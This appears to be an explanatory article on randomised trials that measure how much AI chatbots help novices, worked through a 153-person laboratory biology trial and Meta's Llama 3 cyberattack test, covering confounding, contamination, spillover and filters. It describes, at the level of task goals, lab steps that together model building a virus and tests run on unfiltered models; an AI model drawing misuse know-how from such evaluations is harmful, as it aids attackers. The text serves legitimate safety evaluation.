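# Randomised trials of AI assistance for novices: design, bias and reporting

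## How a trial of AI assistance works, shown on the largest laboratory study

An uplift trial measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers recruit participants, randomly assign them to work with or without the AI, give everyone the same task and compare the results. They call the two groups the AI arm and the control arm. The control arm usually has the internet but no AI. This method is the randomised controlled trial, which medical researchers developed to test treatments and which economists and social scientists later adopted. AI developers and governments are interested in it because they want to know what people can do with AI systems, and in particular whether a chatbot could enable an untrained person to do something dangerous that used to require an expert.

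Uplift is the change in performance that access to the AI causes, and it can be zero or negative. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that "human uplift study" is therefore a bit of a misnomer, because "uplift" suggests improvement and some of these trials, including one with software developers, did not find that AI made people better at their work.

The largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory took place in the summer of 2025, with 153 novices (people with little or no training in the tasks). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.) The trial makes a good worked example because so few people completed the main challenge that a reader can check most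 of the arithmetic by hand.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

Developers usually test a model with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or exercises with known answers. Models now do very well on biology benchmarks. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about what to do when a virology experiment goes wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models, working alone, scored between 55% and 61%. These scores don't show whether a novice with a chatbot is more capable than a virologist.

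But novices with chatbots have also taken the test, and they scored 28%, a little better than the experts and only about half what the models scored on their own. Part of the gap may come from the age of the models, since the latest ones scored 55% to 61% and the novices may have used others. Even so, a person using a model has to think of the right question and judge the answer on a subject they do not know. In a laboratory, they also have to carry it out by hand. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the 153-person trial, notes by analogy in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that memorising a driver's manual does not necessarily predict how well someone drives.

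A benchmark score also doesn't show what the same person could do without the AI. In the trial, 69% of the participants with AI managed to keep human cells alive in culture, but so did 55% of those with only the internet. Most of the 69% would therefore probably have succeeded without a chatbot. If the team had given AI to every participant, it would have lacked this comparison, and the 69% success rate among untrained people would have looked alarming.

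Benchmarks and trials differ mainly in what they measure. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, a benchmark scores a model's outputs against a fixed test, while a trial measures how access to the model affects what people do.

### Eight weeks, five tasks and no teacher

Active Site's team recruited participants around Boston through advertisements at universities, on social media and at community events. Participants had to be adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory skills. Most were undergraduates (81%), half were from a biological field, and 84% scored 10 or lower on a 30-point survey of biology experience. So "novice" here mostly means a college student who has barely worked in a laboratory, rather than a randomly chosen adult.

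All participants received safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI models. The team then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm. Over the next eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) in a fully equipped laboratory. Both arms could search the web, read scientific papers and watch videos, but the team blocked AI tools for the control arm. The AI arm could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and newer ones as they came out, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content. The team chose these companies' models for their scores on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. The trial therefore tested fairly directly how much models with good benchmark scores help beginners.

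Staff gave no technical help. Participants received a goal for each task and had to work out how to reach it, which equipment they needed and which materials to request from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try as many times as they liked. Scientists who did not know which arm a sample came from then checked it against a criterion for success:

- Micropipetting, the warm-up, required participants to measure out very small volumes of liquid with an error of no more than 5%.
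- Cell culture required living, multiplying cells through three consecutive rounds of growth.
- Molecular cloning required two assembled pieces of DNA that matched a reference sequence.
- Virus production required a minimum quantity of a harmless virus.
- RNA quantification required an estimate of an unknown concentration within a factor of two of the true value.

Together the tasks model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, although participants did them as separate exercises. Before the trial started, the team registered its primary outcome, the result used for the main test. This was whether a participant succeeded at the three core tasks of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Active Site says it chose this outcome because a person who fails at any one of these tasks cannot build a virus from start to finish.

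### Why chance has to decide who gets the AI

Take a single participant. There are two results she could have: Y(1), what happens if she gets the AI, and Y(0), what happens if she does not. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The effect of the AI on her is then

Y(1) − Y(0).

The effect of the AI on a participant is 1 if she would succeed only with it, 0 if she would succeed either way or fail either way, and −1 if she would succeed on her own but fail with the AI because it gave her a confident wrong answer. Nobody can observe both results, because she spends the eight weeks in one arm or the other. Statisticians call this way of setting up the problem the potential outcomes framework, and Paskov and colleagues describe it as the basis of randomised trials in every field that uses them.

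Researchers can still estimate the average of these effects over a whole group. Suppose that a share *a* of participants would succeed either way, a share *h* only with the AI, and a share *d* only without it. The expected success rate is *a* + *h* in the AI arm and *a* + *d* in the control arm, so the average effect is the difference, *h* − *d*. A difference of zero could mean that the AI changed nobody's outcome, or that it made ten people succeed and ten others fail.

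Comparing the two arms is fair only if they contain the same mix of people, which is why participants are assigned at random. If they chose for themselves, a useless AI could appear to help. Suppose half are strong students, who complete the tasks 10% of the time with or without the AI, and half are weak students, who complete them 2% of the time either way. If 80% of the strong students and 20% of the weak ones choose the AI, its users succeed 8.4% of the time and non-users 3.6%, so the AI seems to more than double people's chances. Statisticians call this confounding, because a third factor, here ability, affects both who uses the AI and who succeeds.

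The numbers in that example are invented, but ability did matter in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues gave 127 participants a test of nonverbal reasoning at the end of the study. Each additional standard deviation in test score was associated with nearly double the odds of success at cell culture (an odds ratio of 1.91). If the more able participants had chosen to use the AI, the researchers could not have separated its effect from the effect of ability. Random assignment instead produced arms with nearly equal average scores, 114.4 in the AI arm and 115.5 in the control arm.

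The assignment also has to be truly random. A researcher who assigns people by hand may put the keen ones in the arm she hopes will do better, perhaps without noticing. In this trial, an independent statistician assigned people with a computer program that drew its random numbers from a public source run by the US standards agency NIST, at times the team had announced beforehand. Anyone can rerun the program and check the draw. The statistician randomised people separately within the morning and afternoon sessions, only to ensure there were enough workstations.

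Random assignment makes the arms alike on average, but they can still differ in any one trial. Here, by chance, twelve people in the AI arm had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with three in the control arm. Across all levels of education, the difference between the arms was well within what chance produces, and a few extra graduates would tend to favour the AI arm if they made any difference.

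Luck of this kind is chance error. It raises the result in some trials and lowers it in others, and it shrinks as the number of participants grows, whereas bias shifts results in the same direction every time and does not shrink. If the strong students keep choosing the AI, a survey of 100,000 people will be as biased as a survey of 1,000, even though its estimate is more precise. Confidence intervals and P values, which come next, deal only with chance error.

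The potential outcomes framework also has conditions that random assignment cannot guarantee. The treatment should be one well-defined thing, and one person's assignment should not affect another person's result. Paskov and colleagues argue that both conditions are unusually hard to meet in studies of AI, because companies update their models mid-study and AI tools are now built into so much ordinary software that it is difficult to keep a control group from using them.

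### The main result, computed

Four of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 in the control arm (6.6%).

Two common measures for comparing such rates are the risk difference and the risk ratio. The risk difference is the AI arm's rate minus the control arm's (5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points). The risk ratio is the AI arm's rate divided by the control arm's (5.2% / 6.6% = 0.79). "Risk" here means the success rate; the term comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually something bad. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the people with AI seem to have done about a fifth worse.

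With only nine completers in all, though, we can conclude very little from this result yet. If one more person in the AI arm had succeeded, the ratio would have been 0.99. If two more had, it would have been 1.18, and the AI would have appeared to help. Active Site also says that one or two lucky participants can swing the result. The standard error, which measures how far a typical repeat of the trial would stray from the true value by luck, is about 3.8 percentage points for the risk difference, so chance could easily produce the observed gap of 1.4 points. Ten times as many participants would reduce the standard error to about 1.2 points.

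A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. For the risk ratio, Hong and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The 95% means that if researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.24 and 2.62, a claim that needs further assumptions. In practice, the data fit reasonably well with any ratio in the range, from an AI that cuts a novice's chances to about a quarter to one that multiplies them by about two and a half.

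The P value is the probability that luck alone would give the AI arm a result at least as good as the one it got if the AI made no difference. Nine people succeeded. If the AI made no difference, the same nine would have succeeded anyway, and chance would have decided only which arm each of them was in. The probability that four or more of them would land in the AI arm is close to the probability of four or more heads in nine coin tosses, which is 382/512, or 74.6%. The exact calculation, which takes into account that the arms have 77 and 76 places, gives 75.9%, the P = 0.759 in the paper.

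If the AI had no effect, about three in four trials would still produce a result at least this favourable to it, so this result is no evidence that the AI helps. The 76% is not the probability that the AI has no effect, because the calculation assumes that it has none. The test was also one-sided. The team specified in advance that they would test only for an advantage in the AI arm, because that was their hypothesis, so the test could not have detected harm.

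By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if P is below 0.05. In the coin picture, seven of the nine completers being in the AI arm would have given P = 0.086, so significance required at least eight. Completion rates were far below what the team had planned for, so the trial could hardly detect anything but a very lopsided result.

This is why "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference". Active Site says that the data give some confidence that the effect was not large. That is fair if "large" means a fivefold or tenfold increase. But the primary outcome gives no reassurance to a reader who would worry about a doubling, because a ratio of 2 is well inside the interval.

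### Results for each task

Far more people passed individual tasks than passed all three core tasks, so the comparisons for individual tasks are more informative. Hong and colleagues report a risk ratio for each task, and Active Site gives the success rates.

| Task | AI arm | Control arm | Risk ratio (95% interval) | One-sided P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
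| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |

The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with success rates of 68.8% (53 of 77) in the AI arm and 55.3% (42 of 76) in the other. If AI made no difference, a lead at least that big would still appear in about one trial in seventeen (p = 0.059). That is some evidence of a benefit, even though 0.059 is above the 0.05 threshold, but it is not proof. The AI arm also finished this task about six days sooner on average, and across the tasks it tended to complete more of the intermediate steps.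 When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the fact, they estimated roughly a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with wide uncertainty in both directions. The most reasonable reading is probably a modest benefit that the trial was too small to establish.

The AI arm was ahead of the control arm on two of the three core tasks but behind on completing all three. Active Site describes the chance of passing all three as the product of the three separate chances. If the tasks were independent, that would be about 2.0% in the AI arm, or one or two people, and 1.2% in the control arm, or about one person. But four people in the AI arm and five in the control arm completed all three. The successes were not independent, because the same few capable people tended to pass task after task. The primary outcome therefore largely depends on which arm those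 people happened to be in.

The virus production results also need care, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production. Random assignment protects against confounding only when everyone in one arm is compared with everyone in the other. Virus production had 14 successes in the AI arm and 9 in the control arm. Dividing these by the number who passed cell culture gives 14 of 53 (26%) and 9 of 42 (21%), but those groups were no longer formed by chance alone. If the AI helped some weaker participants through cell culture, the 53 include people whose counterparts in the control arm were left out of the comparison, which reintroduces confounding.

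The whole-arm figures also cannot show whether the AI helped participants produce virus or just got more of them to start the task. Participants chose which tasks to work on, and the team released some tasks later than others. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about any single task.

### Why strong models gave so little help

The models had beaten experts on benchmarks, and many experts had expected a bigger effect. Hong and colleagues suggest a few reasons for the gap. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language that novices don't use. Novices also often miss bad answers that an expert would spot. Participants may have underused the models, for instance by not sending them pictures of their work. And some laboratory knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it more by watching and doing than by reading. Both arms named YouTube as their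 most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which fits this last explanation.

Tacit knowledge would be the most reassuring explanation, because a better chatbot might not overcome it. However, a later analysis of the participants' chats gives a reason to doubt that it is the full explanation. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with colleagues at SecureBio and the research institute RAND to study transcripts and notebooks from the trial. They examined a part of the molecular cloning task that people do entirely at a computer, choosing the right materials and method. This takes no manual skill, so the AI should have been most useful here.

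In the original analysis, 60 people in the AI arm requested materials and 56 of them requested the right ones, but only 12 went on to pass the task. These figures may overstate how much of an obstacle the hands-on work was, because many of the 56 had requested several options, with the right ones among them. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people used in their last attempt and found that only 29 had a combination that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 12 out of 29 (41%), rather than 12 out of 56 (21%). They also found that the models had often given wrong advice about which materials to use, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, similarly told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

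The 41% is an upper estimate, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. The people who chose correctly may well have been more able, and the others might have failed at the bench anyway. The recount also concerns success within the AI arm, so it does not turn the trial's null result into a positive one. It does affect how far that result applies to later models. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, a trial with better models could give quite a different result.

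### Other kinds of uplift study

Most uplift studies are very different from an eight-week laboratory trial. In mid-2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers about 16 studies, six of them on biology and others on subjects such as cybersecurity, software engineering and medicine. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. All but one were randomised trials, and seven looked at some form of worst-case misuse. Three will probably never be made public because of security or commercial concerns, so the published record is incomplete.

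The cheapest way to study a dangerous task is to have people plan it on paper. In an early example, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a model, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (P = 0.64). In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe that study and a much larger one of their own, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the larger study, experts scored the plans without knowing who had used a model, and the team confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain.

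One comparison in the same study lacked a control group. To test whether a model improves an existing plan, Gupta and colleagues had one group write plans without the model on one day and revise them with it on the next. But no group revised their plans without the model on the second day, so any improvement could have come from the model or from the extra day's work. Their other comparison, between people who wrote a plan from scratch with the model and people who did so without it, does not have this problem.

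Other studies use tasks that people can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers eight biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked on written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with a technical background and some programming experience did longer coding tasks. The answers are easy to score, but the tasks don't test practical laboratory skills such as keeping cells alive.

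Studies in physical laboratories are rare, and before the 153-person trial the public ones had at most about ten participants. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, tested a protocol on volunteers and came to think that researchers should describe in detail how AI changes the way people work, and should not aim for statistical power or formal hypothesis tests at all. They are right that a hypothesis test on a handful of people is close to worthless, and transcripts can reveal things that a success rate cannot, as the reanalysis of the cloning task did. But even a detailed description of people using AI does not show what they would have done without it, which requires a control arm.

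### Four kinds of validity

Researchers sort the ways a trial can mislead into four categories, and a 2002 textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell is a standard reference for them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* builds on all four, and Paskov and colleagues use three.

Statistical conclusion validity is whether the data are strong enough to support the claim. The 153-person trial's evidence is weak for its primary outcome, because only nine participants completed it, and somewhat stronger for cell culture.

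Internal validity concerns whether the AI, and not something else, caused the difference between the arms. Random assignment makes the comparison fair at the start, but participants who secretly use AI or leave early can still bias it.

External validity is whether the result would hold for other people, tasks, places and AI systems. The participants were mostly students around Boston who used the models available in mid-2025, and both facts limit how far the result generalises.

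Construct validity is whether what researchers measure and compare represents what they want to know. A trial with a poor measure can be otherwise flawless and still produce, in the words of the guidelines, "a credible answer to the wrong question". Construct validity matters for the outcome, since three separate tasks with harmless materials stand in for making a dangerous virus. It matters equally for the control arm, because how useful the AI looks depends on what people without it are allowed to use instead.

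## What each group is allowed to use

Suppose 30% of novices with a chatbot complete a laboratory task. How much the chatbot helped depends on what they would have used without it. The invented success rates in this table illustrate how much the choice of control matters.

| What the control arm has | Success rate in the control arm | Uplift if 30% succeed in the AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 5% | +25 points |
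| Internet search without AI | 20% | +10 points |
| Internet search with AI summaries | 24% | +6 points |
| An older AI model | 27% | +3 points |
| A human expert to ask | 45% | −15 points |

All five results could be correct, because each answers a different question. Paskov and colleagues found wide variation in real studies too, with some control arms limited to basic web search and others able to consult human experts. One researcher they interviewed gave the example of GitHub's Copilot. Programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot arrived, so researchers studying it have to specify whether the control arm has autocomplete.

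Comparing participants who have AI with a control arm that has no tools measures all the help the AI provides, including help a search engine would have provided. This exaggerates the danger of a new chatbot, since anyone planning to misuse one already has the internet. Researchers who study misuse therefore usually give the control arm internet search.

Search engines now often show AI-written summaries above their results, so researchers have to decide whether the control arm should see them. Hong and colleagues blocked them in the 153-person trial, which gave their control arm slightly worse internet search than an ordinary person had in the summer of 2025. Blocking the summaries is the right choice for measuring the effect of AI compared with no AI. The control arm should keep them if the trial is meant to measure what a chatbot adds for someone who already sees AI summaries every day,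 and the effect would probably be smaller.

An older model is the natural control for a company deciding whether to release a new one, because people will have the old one either way. But if each of five releases adds 3 percentage points to the success rate, each looks harmless compared with the previous model, even though together they add 15 points. A researcher in the interviews called this a "boiling frog" problem. A trial can guard against it by adding a third group that has only the internet, as a fixed baseline.

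Using a human expert as the control shows whether AI can replace a teacher or a skilled accomplice. Even a negative result can be worrying, because most people have no expert who would help them with something dangerous. In the invented example, the AI is 15 points worse than an expert, but for people without one, its 30% is a big improvement on 5%.

The 153-person trial barred participants in both arms from getting help from other people. They could read forums such as Reddit but couldn't post on them, and the team blocked email, chatrooms and messaging apps, so only participants in the AI arm could ask a question and get an answer written for them. A real novice could post on a forum or write to a biology student, so the trial may overstate what AI adds to the help novices can normally get.

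The arms should differ only in the AI assistance being tested, whatever the control is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against bundling AI with other advantages, such as extra training or a better interface, and suggests giving the control arm the same interface with the AI features switched off. In the laboratory trial, everyone received training in AI use before random assignment, so the training cannot explain a difference between the arms.

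### When the control arm uses AI anyway

Contamination is the use of AI by participants assigned to work without it. Anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. One of the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that contamination is less of a problem in drug trials, because patients in the control arm probably can't get the drug.

Suppose AI raises a person's chance of success from 40% to 60%, and everyone in the AI arm uses it. If nobody in the control arm does, the difference between the arms is the true effect of 20 points. If a quarter of the control arm secretly uses AI, those people also succeed 60% of the time, which raises the control arm's rate to 45%. The researchers then report an effect of 15 points, a quarter smaller than the true one. In a trial about dangerous capabilities, this error makes the AI look safer than it is.

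People in the AI arm who never open the AI shrink the difference from the other side. To put both into one formula, let *b* be the success rate without AI, *e* the effect of using it, *p*₁ the share of the AI arm that uses AI and *p*₀ the share of the control arm that does. The expected success rate is *b* + *p*₁*e* in the AI arm and *b* + *p*₀*e* in the control arm. Subtracting one from the other gives

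observed difference = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *e*.

Dividing the observed difference by (*p*₁ − *p*₀) therefore recovers the effect of use. In the example, the effect is 15 / (1 − 0.25) = 20 points.

The formula assumes that assignment to an arm affects success only through the use of AI, and not, for instance, by discouraging people who hoped for the chatbot. It also assumes that one participant's use does not affect another's result, that use is all or nothing, and that AI helps the rule-breakers in the control arm as much as it helps people in the AI arm.

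The last assumption can be relaxed. Some people would use AI in either arm and some in neither. Random assignment spreads both types evenly, so they cancel out when one arm is subtracted from the other, leaving the average effect on people who use AI only if assigned to it. Statisticians call this the complier average causal effect. Estimating it requires assuming that nobody uses AI only when told not to. The guidelines recommend comparing the two arms directly as the main analysis and using this estimate as a secondary check.

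### How much contamination the laboratory trial had

Participants in the control arm were asked in a survey, when they finished or left the trial, whether they had used AI during it. Of the 76 participants, 65 said never, two said once, two said occasionally (in no more than a quarter of sessions) and seven gave no answer. In the AI arm, two of the 77 participants withdrew within 48 hours without opening the tools.

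So *p*₁ is 75/77, or 97.4%, and *p*₀ is 4/76, or 5.3%. The difference is 92.1 percentage points, so the comparison between the arms shows about 92% of the effect of use. For cell culture, the observed difference was 13.6 points, and dividing it by 0.921 gives 14.7 points. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of contamination, including a hypothetical 30%.

| Share of the control arm using AI | Difference in use between the arms | Effect of use implied by a 13.6-point difference |
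|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 points | 13.9 points |
| 4 of 76 (5.3%), as reported | 92.1 points | 14.7 points |
| 11 of 76 (14.5%), if all seven who gave no answer used AI | 82.9 points | 16.4 points |
| 30%, hypothetical | 67.4 points | 20.1 points |

The reported contamination is too small to matter much, especially for the primary outcome, where correcting for it changes the difference from −1.4 points to −1.5. Counting the four people as full users probably overstates the problem, because they used AI in only a small part of their sessions. But the number of sessions isn't a reliable guide to how much help someone got, because one good answer at the right moment, such as which materials to order, could help more than weeks of idle chatting.

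At 30%, the trial would be expected to show a difference of only 9.9 points if the true effect of use were 14.7. It would need nearly twice as many participants to detect that difference as reliably as one of 13.6 points.

The correction scales up the estimate and its uncertainty together, so it doesn't strengthen the evidence. The 95% interval for the cell culture difference, −1.8 to 28.1 points, becomes roughly −2.0 to 30.5, which still includes zero.

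Hong and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the four people who admitted using AI, and none of their conclusions changed. This is reassuring, but excluding people would be a poor solution if 25 had used AI. Those who break the rules may be the most determined participants or the most stuck, and nobody can identify their counterparts in the AI arm and remove them too. The dilution formula avoids this problem by keeping everyone in their assigned arm.

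### Blocking, separating and asking

The main uncertainty in this calculation is whether participants told the truth. Those who broke a rule have a reason to deny it, so a trial needs a better safeguard against rule-breaking than asking participants in a survey.

Inside the laboratory, the safeguards against AI use in the control arm were strong. Participants did their research on Chromebooks and smartphones that the study provided, and the team blocked all known AI tools for the control arm on the devices and the network. Software recorded which websites and applications people used. In the AI arm, the team allowed only models from three chosen companies and blocked others, including xAI's Grok, to keep the treatment similar for everyone.

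Sessions lasted four hours, after which participants went home and had access to their own phones. The team forbade both arms to study the tasks outside the laboratory, and forbade the control arm to use AI for help with them at home, but no technical measure enforced either rule. The study's logs would not have recorded a chatbot conversation at home, so the estimate of 5.3% depends largely on participants' honesty.

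The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested several other remedies. One is an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to using AI without penalty. This removes a reason to lie, and researchers can use the answers to estimate *p*₀. Another is to have the two arms attend at different times, or to recruit people from many places, so that the two groups rarely meet. Several also thought it important to reward participants for following the rules, rather than rely only on catching those who break them.

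A bonus for succeeding at the task makes participants try as hard as a motivated attacker might, but it gives the control arm a reason to cheat. A bonus for following the rules avoids this problem but doesn't make people work harder at the task. A trial that pays for success therefore needs to block access to prohibited tools more strictly than one that pays by the hour.

### Spillover between participants

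A control participant can benefit from AI without using it. For example, someone in the AI arm might learn from a chatbot how to keep cells alive and explain it to a friend in the control arm. This is called spillover. Like contamination, it shrinks the difference between the arms, but it is harder to correct for. The friend can truthfully say she never used AI, so she counts as a non-user in *p*₀ and the formula gives the wrong answer.

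Spillover can also happen within the AI arm. If one participant finds a question that gets a good answer and passes it on, the others do better than they would have alone. The trial then measures what AI does for a group that shares tips. That may be the right measure for a class or a workplace, but not for a person acting alone.

In the laboratory trial, the two arms worked in separate rooms, and the team blocked messaging on the study devices. This would have prevented most copying during sessions, though it could not stop participants from talking afterwards. Using separate rooms can also bias the comparison, because a faulty instrument in one room affects only one arm.

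Researchers can assign whole groups at random when people are bound to talk to each other, as in a school. If every student in a class is in the same arm, conversation within the class can't pass AI's help to the control arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends this method, called cluster randomisation, for settings where AI use spreads between people. The results are less precise because members of a class resemble each other and share a teacher, so ten classes of 15 students provide less information than 150 students assigned one by one.

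### Meta's before-and-after test of Llama 3

Researchers can avoid a separate control arm by testing the same people twice, first without AI and then with it. Each person is compared with themselves, so differences in ability between people matter much less, and a small study becomes more precise. But people carry over what they learned in the first test to the second.

Meta used this design in 2024 to test whether its Llama 3 405B model helped people to carry out cyberattacks (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*). The volunteers were 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each had an hour to break into a practice system on Hack The Box, a hacking simulation service, using the internet but no language model. They then had an hour for a different challenge of similar difficulty, using both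 the internet and Llama 3. The team counted how many phases of the attack people completed, from exploring the network to gaining higher privileges, and timed each one.

With the model, the novices completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less per phase. The experts completed 6% fewer phases and took less than two minutes off each one. Neither change in the number of phases was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge in either hour. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main technical report on the models, summarises the result as "insignificant uplift" over having the internet alone.

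The 22% is hard to interpret because the study cannot separate the effect of the AI, *e*, from the effect of everything else that changes between the first hour and the second, *t*. A person who would score *b* in the first hour without AI scores *b* + *t* + *e* in the second hour with it, so the change is *e* + *t*. Practice raises *t*, while tiredness or a harder second challenge lowers it. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may have applied methods they had just learned, and that some may have been rushed in the second hour because the session ran into their meetings. Some volunteers were also reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted the observers to have the complete output.

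The novices' 22% could therefore be entirely due to practice. Or the model may have helped more than the figure suggests, with time pressure hiding some of the benefit. The gap between novices and experts doesn't show which explanation is right, because a beginner probably learns more from a first hour of hacking than an expert does. The study is best read as finding no large benefit in a one-hour test, and it provides very little evidence about a moderate one.

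One solution is to randomise the order, a design called a crossover trial. Half of the volunteers would use AI in the first hour and the other half in the second. For those who start with AI, the score with AI minus the score without it is *e* − *t*. For those who finish with it, the difference is *e* + *t*. The average of the two differences is *e*, because the effect of order cancels out.

This design works only if the AI's help ends when the AI is taken away. Suppose people who start with AI learn something from it that adds *c* to their score in the second hour. Their difference becomes *e* − *t* − *c*, the average becomes *e* − *c*/2, and the trial underestimates the effect. In a study of learning, *c* could easily be large. Two separate arms avoid the problem because each person works under only one condition. Separate arms require more people, but they are the better choice for an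 eight-week laboratory trial, where participants would know far more in the second half than in the first.

### When the model changes during the trial

The AI arm's tools can change during a trial. When the laboratory trial began on June 26, 2025, participants could use models including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and OpenAI's o3. They gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on August 7, day 28 of the 39 days of laboratory sessions, and to Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, day 35.

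Everyone in the AI arm got access to each new model on the same day, and nobody in the control arm did, so the comparison between the arms remained fair. Paskov and colleagues explain that a uniform change like this can leave internal validity intact, but the trial no longer measures the effect of one fixed model. This trial measured the effect of eight weeks' access to three companies' best models as they improved.

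The mix of models also varied by task. About half of the AI arm had succeeded at cell culture within 31 days, before GPT-5 was available, so that result mostly reflects the older models. Participants could start RNA quantification only from session 23, and GPT-5 was available for 12 of the 17 sessions in which they could work on it. The different results for these tasks therefore can't be explained only by how hard the tasks are for AI to help with, and none of them can be quoted as the effect of GPT-5.

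Updates are a worse problem when a company gives them to only some accounts, because people in the same arm then receive different treatments at the same time. Paskov and colleagues count this as a threat to internal validity. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison of the two arms as wholes, but the result averages over two versions in proportions nobody planned. Researchers can't simply compare people who had the new version with those who had the old one, because the company, rather than chance, decided who got which.

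Researchers can prevent this by pinning the version, which means arranging with the developer to keep one exact model available throughout the study. This makes the treatment easier to describe and the trial easier to repeat, but in a long trial, people outside the study may have stopped using that model. Someone with a dangerous project would presumably switch to a better model when it came out, so allowing new models during the trial, as Hong and colleagues did, is more realistic. If new models are allowed, the report should state what was available when, and ideally how much people used each version.

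### Safety filters are part of the treatment

A model's behaviour also depends on the safety measures around it. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that while his or her team was designing a cybersecurity study, the model they planned to use began refusing many more requests, although it was nominally the same model. If that happened halfway through a trial, it would change the treatment, just as replacing the model would.

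Filters also affect what a trial measures. The models in the laboratory trial had no safety classifiers, so the trial estimates what novices could do with the models' knowledge if nothing screened their conversations. This is relevant to people who get around the filters. The trial doesn't estimate the effect of the products the public could use at the time, whose filters would probably make them less helpful for a dangerous task.

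Meta's test likewise measured Llama 3 without its optional safeguards. Wan and colleagues recommend that companies hosting the model add Llama Guard 3, a filter that can detect and block requests for help with cyberattacks. Their human study can't show how much the filter would reduce the help people get, because no participant used the model with the filter on. Measuring this would take a trial with three arms: the internet alone, the internet with the unfiltered model, and the internet with the filtered model. Comparing the first two arms would show how much the unfiltered model helps, and comparing the last two how much of that help the filter removes.

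## How participants' skill with AI changes the result

How much a model helps also depends on the person using it. A novice who describes her problem in full, attaches a photograph and asks follow-up questions is likely to get more help than one who types a vague question and accepts the first answer. Researchers use the word "elicitation" to mean getting the best help an AI system can give. An uplift trial measures a person and a model together, so weak elicitation lowers the result even when the model could have helped.

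Novices can lose much of a model's benefit because the losses at each step multiply. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems when it has all the relevant facts, novices give it those facts 70% of the time, and they act on a right answer 50% of the time. If they fail in all other cases, they succeed in 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 31.5% of cases. If people with only the internet succeed 30% of the time, the measured uplift is 1.5 percentage points. If training raised the rate at which novices supply the facts to 90% and the rate at which they act on right answers to 80%, their success rate with the same model would be 64.8%, an uplift of almost 35 points.

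### Where people lose the help a model could give

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured these losses in a medical setting in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written descriptions of everyday medical situations, with causes ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to decide what care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought relevant. The team randomly assigned them to use one of three AI models or, in the control arm, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control arm used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

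The team also gave the full descriptions directly to the models. The table shows how often each model, and the people using it, named at least one condition from a list doctors had written.

| Model | Model alone, with the full description | Model in conversation with a participant | Participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | below 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | below 34.5% |
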